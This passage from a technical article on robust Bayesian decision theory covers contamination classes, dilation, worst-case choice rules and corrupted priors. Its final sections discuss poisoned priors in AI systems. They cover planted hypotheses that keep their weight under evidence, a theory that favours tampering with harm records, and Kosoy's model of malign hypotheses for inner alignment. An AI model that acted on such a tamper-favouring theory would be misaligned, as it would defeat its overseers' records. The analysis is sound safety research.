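The value of b depends on what the bystander would have done after "Carl". If the plan was to refuse after "Carl", b is zero and it is better to refuse after "Ben" too, since buying could lose $1. The bystander therefore has to choose a complete plan first. Buying after both answers has an expected profit of $1, which is better than never buying, and the update ensures the bystander still wants to follow this plan after hearing the answer.

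This property is called dynamic consistency. Its drawback is that two bystanders with the same priors who heard the same answer can act differently because of an answer the guard never gave. That violates what economists call consequentialism, the principle that things that could have happened but didn't shouldn't affect a choice. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, explain that in a standard model of choice with inexact probabilities, an agent who satisfies both principles and keeps the same ranking of outcomes must have a single probability distribution. They keep consequentialism and weaken dynamic consistency, requiring it only when the agent compares an action with a fixed payoff. Contamination classes satisfy these weaker requirements if the agent conditions every prior.

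### Dilation, contraction and sure loss

Gong and Meng identify two other defects, contraction and sure loss. In contraction, the reverse of dilation, the interval narrows whatever the observation, as if the agent had learned something just by asking. In a sure loss, the whole interval moves above or below its old position whatever the observation.

Maximum-likelihood updating produces a sure loss in the prisoners' puzzle. Before the guard speaks, the $12 ticket is worth $4 to the bystander, who would sell one for $4.50. After either answer it is worth $6, so the bystander would buy it back for $5.50 and lose a dollar for certain. Under the geometric rule the ticket becomes worthless after either answer, so the bystander would buy it for $3.50 before the guard speaks and sell it for 50 cents afterward, a sure loss of $3.

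Conditioning every prior never leads to contraction or sure loss. Some prior gives A its lower probability, and that prior's posterior probabilities for A must average to the same number, so they can't all be higher. But Gong and Meng also prove that this rule's intervals are always at least as wide as those of the Dempster and geometric rules, so if either of those rules dilates, conditioning every prior does too.

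They illustrate the differences with an invented election poll that asks people for their party and their preferred candidate. Forty percent answer both questions, 20 percent give only a party, 20 percent give only a candidate and 20 percent answer neither. Support for one candidate could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes this range as follows:

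| Update rule | Range after learning the party |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 17 to 83 percent |
| Dempster | 29 to 71 percent |
| Geometric | 33 to 67 percent |

Dempster's rule dilates here, and the geometric rule contracts. The same opposition holds for all the sets Gong and Meng study, which include contamination classes. If an observation with two outcomes dilates an event under one of these rules, it contracts that event under the other.

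Avoiding sure loss also conflicts with learning from ignorance. If the probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1, conditioning every prior on any observation with positive lower probability leaves that range unchanged. The geometric rule does the same. Dempster's rule can give a narrower range but permits sure losses, so none of the three rules achieves both.

Gong and Meng trace these problems to missing information about how the observation came about. In one of their examples, a boxer fights a wrestler, nobody knows who is stronger, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a chance of exactly one half, while conditioning every prior still allows any value. If the witness happened to see both events and noticed that they matched, the wide range is reasonable. If the witness knows that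 the coin decides the fight, one half is correct. The analyst has to specify which case applies, because the update rule doesn't determine it.

### Is dilation an objection to sets of priors?

The most discussed objection involves a fair coin and a second coin whose probability β of heads could be anywhere from, say, 0.1 to 0.9. The tosses are independent, and someone who has seen both announces whether they match. A match has probability one half for every β, and the fair coin shows heads in a fraction β of the matches and 1 − β of the mismatches. Either announcement therefore changes the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that similar cases arise whenever someone has an inexact probability for an event and can toss fair coins.

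In 2010 the philosopher Roger White called this a decisive counterexample to inexact probabilities, because it seems absurd to become less sure about a fair coin on hearing that it matches a coin one knows nothing about. James Joyce replied in 2011 that the announcement is highly relevant evidence, even for someone who knows nothing about the second coin. Pedersen and Wheeler say that each is partly right, and that a consistent set of priors can leave the estimate for the fair coin unchanged after the announcement. But if every prior makes the tosses independent, the probability after a match is β. Avoiding dilation therefore means giving up either the independence or the wide range for β.

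Joyce's position is stronger when the bets on offer may depend on the announcement. If β is 0.2, only a fifth of the matches show heads on the fair coin. An agent who still assigns one half to heads and pays 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads loses an average of 20 cents per bet if the offer comes only after matches. If the offer comes after every announcement, the same policy earns an average of 10 cents per bet. The wide interval is a useful warning when offers follow only matches, but it can lead the agent to refuse a profitable bet when they follow every announcement.

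Dilation can also result from a badly chosen set of priors. An analyst who knows that two coins are tossed in separate rooms, with no plausible connection, should include only priors that make the tosses independent. In the contaminated version with ε = 0.1, the widening came from distributions q that make the tosses dependent. If the analyst contaminates each coin's bias separately and keeps the tosses independent, the interval for the second coin stays at 0.45 to 0.55 after either result. In a discussion printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's article, Constantinos Goutis argues that the uncertainty about how the events are connected was there from the start, and the observation only reveals it.

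Despite this reply, dilation still violates the plausible principle that a bet should be unacceptable now if it would be clearly unacceptable after every possible observation. Wasserman finds this violation unacceptable. How serious the objection is depends on why the agent has a set of priors. If the set stands for an exact prior that the analyst hasn't finished eliciting, asking more questions can reduce the dilation, but that remedy isn't available when the agent's evidence doesn't support an exact prior.

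Some decisions are unaffected by the widening. Before the guard spoke, Adam and Carl each had exactly a 1/3 chance of parole. Suppose the guard has said "Ben" and Adam can swap fates with Carl. Adam's chance is now between 0 and 1/2, and Carl's is between 1/2 and 1, so Adam should swap under every prior.

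## Choosing an action under a contaminated prior

Adam could decide to swap fates with Carl because swapping was better under every prior in the set. When different priors favor different actions, an agent needs a further rule. The most common rule ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over the set. For a contamination class with unrestricted q, this lowest expected utility has a short formula.

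### The worst-case value of an act

An act gives a utility u(θ) for each hypothesis θ. Under the prior (1 − ε)π0 + εq, its expected utility is (1 − ε) times its expected utility under π0, plus ε times the average of u(θ) under q. That average is lowest when q puts all its mass on the hypothesis with the worst utility. So the worst-case value before any data is

(1 − ε)E0(u) + ε inf u(θ),

where E0 is the expectation under the base prior and "inf", the counterpart of "sup", means the smallest value.

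Suppose an operator must decide whether to start a process that may be unsafe. "Proceed" gains 10 if the process is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, while "hold" gives 0 either way. The base prior gives "safe" a probability of 0.999, so proceeding has an expected utility of 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. With ε = 0.01, its worst-case value is

0.99 × 8.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1.10,

and the operator holds. The two acts are equally good when 8.99(1 − ε) = 1,000ε, which gives ε = 8.99/1,008.99, or about 0.0089.

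Proceeding is worthwhile only if the probability of "unsafe" is below 10/1,010, or 0.99 percent. With ε = 0.01, the upper probability of "unsafe" is 1.1 percent, up from 0.1 percent under the base prior. Doubt of less than one percent is therefore enough to reverse a choice that looked clear under the base prior.

### A compromise between Bayes and minimax

The same formula appears in older work on statistical decisions. Abraham Wald's minimax rule uses no prior. It chooses the procedure whose maximum risk over all hypotheses is lowest, where risk is the expected loss when a given hypothesis is true. *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposed a compromise that considers only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount, and picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed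 from experience.

When outcomes are measured as losses, the contamination rule minimises (1 − ε) times the average risk plus ε times the maximum risk. If a procedure achieves this minimum for some ε below 1, any other procedure with the same or a lower maximum risk must have at least as high an average risk, since otherwise its total would be smaller. The minimising procedure therefore also solves Hodges and Lehmann's problem when the limit on maximum risk is set to the procedure's own maximum risk.

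The two versions can still lead to different behaviour. If the operator may randomise and accepts a worst expected loss of at most 50, Hodges and Lehmann's rule has the operator proceed with probability 0.05, for an expected gain of 0.45 under the base prior. With a fixed ε, the expected value is linear in the probability of proceeding, so the operator either always proceeds or never does, except when ε is exactly at the threshold of 0.0089. A loss limit is probably easier to set for someone who knows what loss is tolerable, while ε suits someone who can judge how far to trust the prior. Koenker and Gu's *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 approach to make the removal of Gaussian noise from data less sensitive to the initial prior.

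### Axioms for worst-case preferences

Economists arrived at the same rule by asking which preferences it represents. Daniel Ellsberg's paradox was one motivation. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or blue. The first has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this, because red and blue can't both have a probability below one half in the second urn. A set of priors can explain it, because the lowest probability that the set gives each colour can be below one half.

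Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), kept most of the standard axioms. The agent can compare any two acts, its comparisons are transitive and continuous, and if one act is at least as good as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high. Under the standard independence axiom, an agent that prefers one act to another still does after a lottery mixes each of them with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this axiom to apply only when the third act pays the same in every state.

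They also added uncertainty aversion, which requires that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. With the second urn, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and blue wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. This is called maxmin expected utility. The theorem allows any such set. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, added two axioms that make it a contamination class:

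- No act is better than a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. For "proceed" with ε = 0.01, this lottery is worth −0.10, which is indeed more than −1.10.
- Each act is then as good as a lottery that gives its worst outcome with probability ε and some fixed outcome otherwise. The fixed outcomes must behave like ordinary expected utilities, so that the one for a mixture of two acts is the same mixture of their fixed outcomes. For "proceed", the fixed outcome is worth 8.99.

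These conditions and the standard axioms all hold exactly when the agent ranks acts by the worst-case formula, with a unique base prior. In principle, an observer could measure the agent's ε from the values it places on bets. If utility is proportional to money, a ticket that pays a dollar if A happens is worth (1 − ε)π0(A) dollars to the agent, and one that pays a dollar if A doesn't happen is worth (1 − ε)(1 − π0(A)) dollars. Together the tickets always pay exactly a dollar, but their separate values add up to only 1 − ε dollars, so the difference is ε.

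The theorems show that worst-case choice is coherent in a precise sense, but they give someone who rejects the uncertainty aversion axiom no reason to choose this way. A Bayesian with a single prior does not need that axiom, because mixing two acts they consider equally good never makes them better off.

### Losses without a limit

If the loss from an unsafe process has no limit, the worst-case value of proceeding is minus infinity for every ε above 0, so the operator holds. If the loss is finite, the threshold for ε falls towards zero as the loss grows. For example, if the loss is a million and the base probability of an unsafe process is one in a million, proceeding still has an expected utility of about 9 under the base prior, but the operator holds once ε exceeds about nine in a million.

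When every available act has an unlimited loss, the rule can't rank them. This happens when someone must estimate a number θ that could take any real value before seeing any data, and the loss is the squared error.

Agents who don't use the worst case can face the same difficulty. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) repeats an example from Kadane and Chuang (1978). With squared error, the best estimate of θ is its mean. If the mean is 0 and a share 1/n of the probability is moved to the value n², the mean becomes n. As n increases, the contamination shrinks towards zero but the estimate grows without limit. For example, moving 1% of the probability to 10,000 raises the best estimate to 100, and moving 0.1% to a million raises it to 1,000.

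Bounded utilities prevent this. If all utilities lie within a range of width W, contamination changes the expected utility of any act by at most εW. Stanca proves more generally that, for a compact set of bounded, continuous acts, the best attainable expected utility approaches its value under a given distribution as the prior approaches that distribution. Data can also help, as when the normal likelihood kept the range of posterior means finite.

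### Deciding before or after the data

Under Γ-minimax, the decision maker chooses a decision rule before seeing the data, specifying an action for each possible observation, to minimise the worst expected loss over the class of priors. Under conditional Γ-minimax, the decision maker observes the data first, updates every prior, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case posterior expected loss. Brani Vidakovic's tutorial *Γ-Minimax* places the approach between Bayesian and minimax decisions. If the class has only one prior, both versions give the ordinary Bayesian decision.

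With more than one prior, the best plan made in advance can conflict with the best action after an observation. Let ε = 0.005 in the operator's problem, so that proceeding has a worst-case value of 8.95 − 5 = 3.95. The operator sees a fair coin toss before deciding. The coin is independent of safety under π0, but q may be any joint distribution of safety and the coin. Before the toss, the best plan is to proceed whatever the coin shows. After either result, the contaminating fraction can rise to 0.005/(0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005), or 0.00995, which is above the threshold of 0.0089. The worst-case value of proceeding is then −1.05, so under conditional Γ-minimax the operator holds whichever side comes up.

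As with the ticket on the second coin, the worst prior is different after each result. Each worst prior puts all 0.005 of the contamination on the result that occurred, so the conditional rule in effect counts the contamination twice.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such disagreements as two games against a bookie who picks the prior. Γ-minimax is the right strategy if the bookie has to pick before the observation, and the conditional version is right if the bookie can pick after seeing it. One of their examples resembles the two coins with an unknown connection, except that the agent has to predict the second variable, which equals 1 with probability 2/3. The best plan is to always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time, but the conditional rule has the agent guess at random, which is wrong half the time.

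An ordinary error in a prior doesn't change when the data arrive, so the first game seems to describe it better. The second game suits an opponent who can react to what the agent sees.

The two versions can also disagree when the likelihood is known. Suppose the physician has only a weak test, which is positive for 60 percent of ill patients and 40 percent of healthy ones. With ε = 0.1, the probability of disease is between 1.3 and 15.5 percent after a positive result and between 0.6 and 7.5 percent after a negative one. Both ranges include 4.8 percent, where treating and waiting have equal expected losses. If the physician may randomise, the conditional rule is to treat with probability 20/21 whatever the result, because the expected loss is then 0.952 for healthy and ill patients alike. A physician who plans in advance can reduce this loss to 0.930 for both by always treating after a positive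 result and treating with probability 0.88 after a negative one.

Grünwald and Halpern show that the disagreement disappears when the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the observation probabilities from one member and the posterior for each observation from any member, possibly a different one each time. The class in the coin example is not rectangular because it contains no prior that combines the worst case after heads with the worst case after tails.

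### Prior sets that suit the conditional rule

The conditional rule is usually easier to compute, and an agent who uses it never has to stick to a plan that looks wrong after the data arrive. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, works out when the rule is justified for sets of priors that all give the data the same marginal likelihood.

Lim first rewrites the conditional rule as a plan made in advance against a larger set of beliefs, in which the worst prior may differ from one observation to the next. Averaging these beliefs over the observations can produce a prior that the agent had ruled out.

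In Lim's example, an official is considering a policy whose effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the official's own population differs from this by at most 1, and the official believes it averages zero. Suppose a noisy study identifies the correct sign with probability 0.8. After a bad result, the worst prior has possible effects of −3 and 3, with an expected effect of −1.8. After a good result, the worst prior has possible effects of −1 and 1, with an expected effect of 0.6. These two expected effects average −0.6, although the effect averages zero under every prior in the official's set. An official who used them to choose between always approving and always rejecting the policy would reject it, even though the two options are equally good under the original set.

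Lim proves that the conditional rule keeps the original set of priors if and only if the set is "partially identified", which requires two conditions. First, each group of hypotheses that the data can't distinguish must have the same probability under every prior, so the priors differ only in how they spread probability within groups. Second, the spread within one group must not restrict the spread within the others. The official's set fails the second condition because requiring a zero average ties the positive effects to the negative ones. For sets that meet both conditions, Lim also proves that a more informative experiment is never worth less under the conditional rule than a less informative one.

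A contamination class qualifies if it keeps the base probability of every group and contaminates only within groups. In the coin example, q must give heads and tails probability one half each. The 0.005 is then divided evenly between them, so ε is still 0.005 after the toss and the operator proceeds as planned.

The restriction rules out any doubt about what the data can reveal. The ordinary class with unrestricted q doesn't satisfy it when the data are informative, because changing q changes the data's marginal likelihood. Lim treats the rule chosen in advance as the benchmark, since it always preserves both the set of priors and the model. For the ordinary class, this favours choosing the rule in advance, provided the agent can stick to it.

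### Computing a rule in advance

Planning in advance means searching over complete rules, and finding an exact minimax rule is NP-hard in general. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, settle for a rule whose worst-case risk is within a chosen error of the minimum. They call this error ε, but it has nothing to do with the contaminating fraction and is written τ here. Their method selects a random mixture from a menu of I rules, using a procedure known as the hedge algorithm:

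1. Give every rule the same weight.
2. Find the hypothesis under which the weighted mixture has the highest risk.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−η × its risk under that hypothesis), where η is a fixed step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the weights over all rounds.

If every risk lies between 0 and M, 2M² ln(I)/τ² rounds are enough. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that, for large menus, no method using the same kind of information can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor.

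For a contamination class, step 2 searches for the worst prior instead of the worst hypothesis. The search is easy because, by the worst-case formula, the worst q sits on the hypothesis where the mixture's risk is highest. The physician with the weak test has four possible rules, since either test result can lead to treating or waiting, and no rule has an expected loss above M = 2.18 under any prior in the class. About 132,000 rounds of simple arithmetic guarantee a result within 0.01 of the minimum. The number of rounds grows with the square of M, so rare but enormous losses make the computation long, and the guarantee doesn't cover unbounded losses.

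In models with many unknowns, step 2 can be the hard part. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues used the method to choose experimental sites whose results would carry over to other places. Picking sites uniformly at random was generally not close to minimax. In some cases the algorithm put almost all the probability on the one site closest to each of the places the policy was meant for.

### Maximality, E-admissibility and regret

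Other rules use the same set of priors but don't rank acts by their worst case. With ε = 0.01, the expected utility of proceeding ranges from −1.10 to 9.00.

Maximality, which Peter Walley favoured, rejects an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility under every prior. E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, permits an act if it is best under at least one prior. Both rules permit the operator either to proceed or to hold.

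Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are three acts. Suppose a pilot run gains 1 if the process is safe and loses 120 if it is unsafe, so its expected utility ranges from 0.88 to −0.33. Maximality permits the pilot because it is better than holding under the most favourable prior and better than proceeding under the least favourable one. E-admissibility rejects it because under every prior either proceeding or holding is better than the pilot. If the operator may randomise, maximality also rejects the pilot, because proceeding with probability 0.1 and otherwise holding has the same expected gain of 1 if the process is safe and a smaller expected loss of 100 if it is unsafe.

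Minimax regret means choosing the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Proceeding is 1.10 worse than holding under the least favourable prior, while holding is 9.00 worse than proceeding under the most favourable prior. An operator using this rule therefore proceeds as long as ε is below about 0.018, twice the threshold for the worst-case rule.

| Rule, without randomising | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
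|---|---|---|---|
| Base prior alone | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Worst-case expected utility | Proceed | Hold | Hold |
| Minimax regret | Proceed | Proceed | Hold |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Proceed | Either | Either |

Regret can also be calculated after seeing the data. With squared error, an estimate's regret under a given prior is its squared distance from that prior's posterior mean, so the midpoint of the range of posterior means minimizes the largest regret. In the normal example at x = 3, that range was 1.88 to 2.69, which gives an estimate of about 2.3. Gómez-Déniz used this criterion to derive formulas that calculate insurance premiums from the past claims of a policyholder and of the whole portfolio.

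Regret is usually criticised for depending on the menu of available acts. Suppose the operator can also buy a contract that pays 1,000 if the process is unsafe and costs 1 if it is safe. With ε = 0.01, the contract is worth 10.00 under the least favourable prior. The largest regret rises to 11.10 for proceeding but only to 10.00 for holding, so holding now ranks above proceeding, although neither act has changed.

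### Caution, indecision and the worst state

Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that someone who follows Wald's minimax rule "treats all situations with extreme pessimism", whatever the evidence. A contamination class with a small ε is much less extreme. With ε = 0.01, the operator acts like a Bayesian who thinks the process has a 1.1 percent chance of being unsafe. Grünwald and Halpern add that minimax choices often match those of a Bayesian whose prior is as spread out as the known facts allow, and few people would call such a prior pessimistic.

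An agent who still finds the rule too cautious can give some of the ε share to the best outcome. Eichberger and colleagues characterise preferences that allow this, and contamination is the special case in which the best outcome gets no extra weight. At ε = 0.01, the operator would proceed if just 11 percent of the share went to the best outcome. It is hard to see what evidence could settle how much of the share the best outcome should get.

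Watson and Holmes prefer to take the worst case over distributions within a limited Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's own. This divergence is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old. Their method shifts probability towards bad hypotheses without creating spikes on them. However, the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something the original excluded, so the method doesn't protect against a possibility that the base prior wrongly ruled out, whereas contamination gives that possibility an upper probability of ε.

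A more serious problem is that the formula depends on a single worst state. Suppose that holding could also end in a loss of 1,000, perhaps because someone else starts the process anyway, and that π0 gives this no probability. Both acts then incur the same penalty of 1,000ε, and the operator proceeds for every ε below 1. So the decision can depend on whether somebody listed a remote disaster as a possible outcome of holding. The agent can restrict q to contaminations it considers plausible, but that requires the judgement about remote possibilities that an unrestricted q was meant to avoid.

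Maximality and E-admissibility avoid excess caution but leave many choices undecided. Critics also say that they ignore most of the set of priors. At ε = 0.01, proceeding is better over 89 percent of the range of probabilities for "unsafe", yet both rules permit either act. Defenders can answer that the length of an interval does not measure probability. An agent who could say how likely each prior was would average them into a single prior and would not need a set.

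Levi let the agent use a further test to choose among the E-admissible acts, such as comparing their worst outcomes. With that test, the operator would hold. The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. An operator whose process is already running would then leave it running, and one who hasn't started it would hold, even though their beliefs and payoffs are the same.

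## When the agent's own prior is the corrupted one

So far the agent has known the base prior π0 and asked what might have to be mixed into it. An agent whose beliefs are already corrupt has the reverse problem. Its held prior is

p = (1 − ε)g + εq,

where g is the clean prior and q is whatever the corruption added. The agent knows p but not g. If it has an upper limit for ε, however, it can put bounds on g.

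### Bounds on the clean prior

Since q(A) can't be negative, (1 − ε)g(A) can't exceed p(A). For every event A, therefore,

g(A) ≤ p(A)/(1 − ε).

Applying this to the event that A doesn't happen gives a lower bound of (p(A) − ε)/(1 − ε), or zero if that is negative. There are no other constraints on g, because if g satisfies the upper bound for every event, the remainder p − (1 − ε)g can serve as εq.

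Suppose the physician's 1 percent comes from a held prior, a tenth of which may be corrupt. The clean prior then gives the disease a probability between 0 and 1.1 percent. In the classical problem, with the same 1 percent and the same ε, the range was 0.9 to 10.9 percent. The corruption may have supplied the whole 1 percent, but it can't have lowered the clean prior's probability of disease by more than a tenth.

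Treatment is worthwhile above 4.8 percent, so before the test, waiting is better under every possible clean prior. After a positive test, the clean posterior is between 0 and 9.6 percent, so the better decision depends on which clean prior the agent would have had. This is also the reverse of the classical problem, where doubt about the prior affected the decision before the test but not after a positive result.

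The same bounds appear in horse racing. A fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens is p(A). An organiser who sells the ticket at that price but keeps a share τ of every payout is in effect charging p(A)/(1 − τ) for a ticket that pays the full 1. *The Pari-Mutuel Model* (Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon, 2009) studies this price, capped at 1, as an upper probability. Replacing the commission τ with ε gives the upper bound on the clean prior.

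To find the worst expected loss, the agent looks for the clean prior that puts as much probability as possible on the hypotheses with the largest losses. It can do this by ranking the hypotheses from smallest loss to largest, removing the first ε of p's probability, and averaging the losses over what remains. If t is the loss at which the removal stops, the result is

t + Ep[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − ε),

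where L is the loss and Ep the expectation under p. Financial risk managers often call this average the expected shortfall, while Pelessoni and colleagues call it Tail Value-at-Risk. A bank typically averages the worst few percent of its losses. An agent with ε = 0.01 averages the worst 99 percent, which is a much milder form of caution.

The operator's problem shows how mild it is. Proceeding gains 10 if the process is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, and the held prior gives "safe" a probability of 0.999. Removing 0.01 from the favourable side leaves 0.989 on the gain and 0.001 on the loss, so the worst-case value is

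(0.989 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000)/0.99 = 8.98.

The value under p itself is 8.99. When the base prior was 0.999, the same ε lowered the value to −1.10 and the operator held. Now the operator proceeds unless ε is above about 0.90.

Very large losses no longer dominate the decision when the held prior is the corrupted one. Suppose the loss is a million and the held prior gives "unsafe" a probability of one in a million. Under the classical rule, the operator should hold once ε exceeds about nine in a million. Here, an ε of 0.01 lowers the value of proceeding only from 9.00 to 8.99, because the clean prior can't have given "unsafe" a much higher probability than the held prior does.

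### Adding beliefs and deleting them

These bounds are reassuring only if the corruption did nothing but add to the original prior. If p gives a hypothesis probability zero, the upper bound implies that g did too. An adversary who wanted the operator to proceed would do better to remove the reasons for thinking the process unsafe, and the mixture formula doesn't allow for that.

Statisticians who study corrupted data make the same distinction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes Huber's adversary as able only to add outliers, while an adversary limited by total variation distance can also remove good data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) also covers subtractive contamination, in which the adversary removes a fraction of the distribution and adds nothing.

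Applied to a prior, deletion leads back to the classical model. Suppose the corruption removed a share ε of g and rescaled the rest to form p. If r is the distribution of the removed part, then

g = (1 − ε)p + εr.

The clean prior is now in an ordinary contamination class with the held prior as its base. The classical worst-case calculation is therefore right for an agent that may have lost beliefs. For the operator, with ε = 0.01, the types of corruption compare as follows:

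| What the corruption could do | Clean probability of "unsafe" | Worst value of proceeding | Operator holds once ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add beliefs | 0 to 0.101% | 8.98 | 0.90 |
| Delete beliefs | 0.099 to 1.099% | −1.10 | 0.0089 |
| Change beliefs in either way, within total variation distance ε | 0 to 1.1% | −1.11 | 0.0089 |

An agent can also set separate limits for the two kinds of damage. If the corruption deleted a share d and then added a share e, the clean probability of A is at most

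(1 − d)p(A)/(1 − e) + d.

This is a "vertical barrier model", from a family of models that Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig introduced in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (2019). The barrier is the constant d, which stays in the bound even when p(A) is zero. *Evaluating uncertainty with Vertical Barrier Models* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2024) shows that the pari-mutuel, contamination and total variation models are all special cases. Of the three, only the pari-mutuel model's margin above p(A) vanishes as p(A) approaches zero.

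If the operator allows for a tenth of the prior having been planted and a thousandth having been deleted, the upper probability of "unsafe" is 0.21 percent and proceeding is worth 7.87. The possible additions lower the value by 0.11, and the possible deletion, though a hundred times smaller, lowers it by another 1.01.

The difference between adding and deleting matters much less when samples are contaminated than when the prior is. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares how many readings a statistician needs to tell two known distributions apart under different kinds of contamination. Total variation contamination is strictly stronger than Huber's at the same ε, but doubling ε in Huber's model makes up for the difference, apart from a constant factor in the number of readings. Roughly speaking, an adversary who can't make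 two distributions look alike by removing readings from one can add readings to the other instead. With a held prior, adding beliefs can't substitute for deleting them in this way. The operator would still be right to proceed if half the prior consisted of planted beliefs, but deleting one percent of it is enough to reverse the decision.

Which limit matters more depends on how the corruption happened. Somebody might only add a false theory to the agent's beliefs, but poisoned training data can also remove a true hypothesis, because examples that contradict it drive its probability towards zero.

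### What evidence does to the corrupt part

If the corruption only added beliefs, the agent's posterior is still a mixture of the posteriors from g and q. After updating, the weight on the corrupt part, q, is λ instead of ε, and the agent doesn't know λ.

Taking the worst case over q after every observation soon makes the bounds useless. If the agent has observed an event B, and q may relate hypotheses to observations in any way, the formulas that Pelessoni and colleagues derive in effect raise the contaminating fraction from ε to ε/p(B). One toss of a fair coin, independent of safety under p, raises the operator's ε from 0.01 to 0.02, but the upper probability of "unsafe" goes only from 0.101 to 0.102 percent. After seven tosses, however, any particular sequence has probability 1/128, which is less than 0.01. The corrupt part could have supplied all of that probability, so the bounds on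 "unsafe" run from 0 to 1.

That worst case requires q to have assigned all its probability to the exact sequence that came up, in which case q would have 56 percent of the posterior. This happens once in 128 times, and otherwise q's posterior weight is zero. Its average posterior weight is therefore 0.4 percent, less than its prior weight.

The same limit holds for any q. Suppose that the data come from g, meaning that g's probabilities are correct for them. Write r for the ratio m(x|q)/m(x|g), so that

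λ = εr/(1 − ε + εr).

When the data come from g, the expected posterior weight of q is at most its prior weight ε, no matter how cleverly someone designed q. The average of the ratio r = m(x|q)/m(x|g) is at most 1, because multiplying r by m(x|g) gives m(x|q), and these probabilities sum to at most 1. The posterior weight λ rises more and more slowly as r increases, so the average of λ is at most its value at the average of r. That value is at most ε, because λ equals ε at r = 1.

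The corrupt part can still predict well by chance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a result by Jean Ville that limits how likely this is. If a quantity is never negative and isn't expected to rise, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The ratio r starts at 1 and has this property. For q to reach half the posterior, r has to reach (1 − ε)/ε, and the chance of that is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the chance is at most about 1 percent over any number of observations.

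There is also a limit on how much the corruption can damage the agent's predictions. A forecaster's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Since p gives every sequence of data at least (1 − ε) times the probability that g gives it, p's total log-loss exceeds g's by at most

−log(1 − ε).

This limit is 0.010 for ε = 0.01 and 0.105 for ε = 0.1, using natural logarithms. It holds for every sequence, and therefore on average, and it doesn't grow with time. It also limits wrong forecasts, by a standard inequality between log-loss and total variation distance. If ε = 0.01 and the data come from g, the expected number of times p's forecast differs from g's by 0.1 or more is at most about one half over the agent's whole life.

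### How the corrupt part can keep its weight

Evidence reduces λ, the posterior weight on the contamination q, only when q predicts the data worse than the uncorrupted prior g does. If the planted hypotheses make the same predictions as g but add a false claim about something nobody has measured, the marginal likelihood ratio r stays at 1 and λ stays at its prior value, ε.

An agent's prior can be corrupted without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues consider an AI system that learns from records of which actions caused harm. Under one theory, the records show when harm occurred. Under a rival theory, harm is simply whatever the records show. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes. If somebody tampers with the records, the rival predicts the false entries better, and its probability rises relative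 to the true theory's, perhaps dramatically. The theories disagree most when the agent has to judge whether tampering is harmful, and no earlier observation helps it decide between them.

The limit on λ also depends on g being a good description of the data. If one particular hypothesis is true and g gave it only a weight w, then m(x|g) may be as low as w times the true probability of the data. The average of r can then be as high as 1/w, and the limit on the expected value of λ rises to

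ε/[(1 − ε)w + ε].

Suppose g spreads its probability evenly over 100 theories, one of which is true, and the planted part is a copy of the true theory with a false claim attached. With ε = 0.01, the copy starts with a probability of 0.01 and the true theory with 0.0099. Once the evidence has eliminated the other 99 theories, the copy has just over half of the posterior, which is the limit given by the formula. With 1,000 theories, the copy ends up with 91 percent.

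An agent with the clean prior had to learn which theory was true, whereas the planted copy was right from the start, so Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the copy. An adversary who knows more than the agent can therefore turn a small share of the prior into a large share of the posterior. The limit on log-loss relative to the true theory also weakens, to −log(1 − ε) − log w, but nearly all of this is the ordinary loss from learning, which an uncorrupted agent would also incur.

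### Malign capacity

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, has used this kind of mixture to model a problem in AI called inner alignment, which concerns whether training gives a system the goals its designers intended. The prior is

ζ = (1 − ε)β + εμ,

where β is the benign part and μ consists of malign hypotheses, whose predictions serve some purpose of their own.

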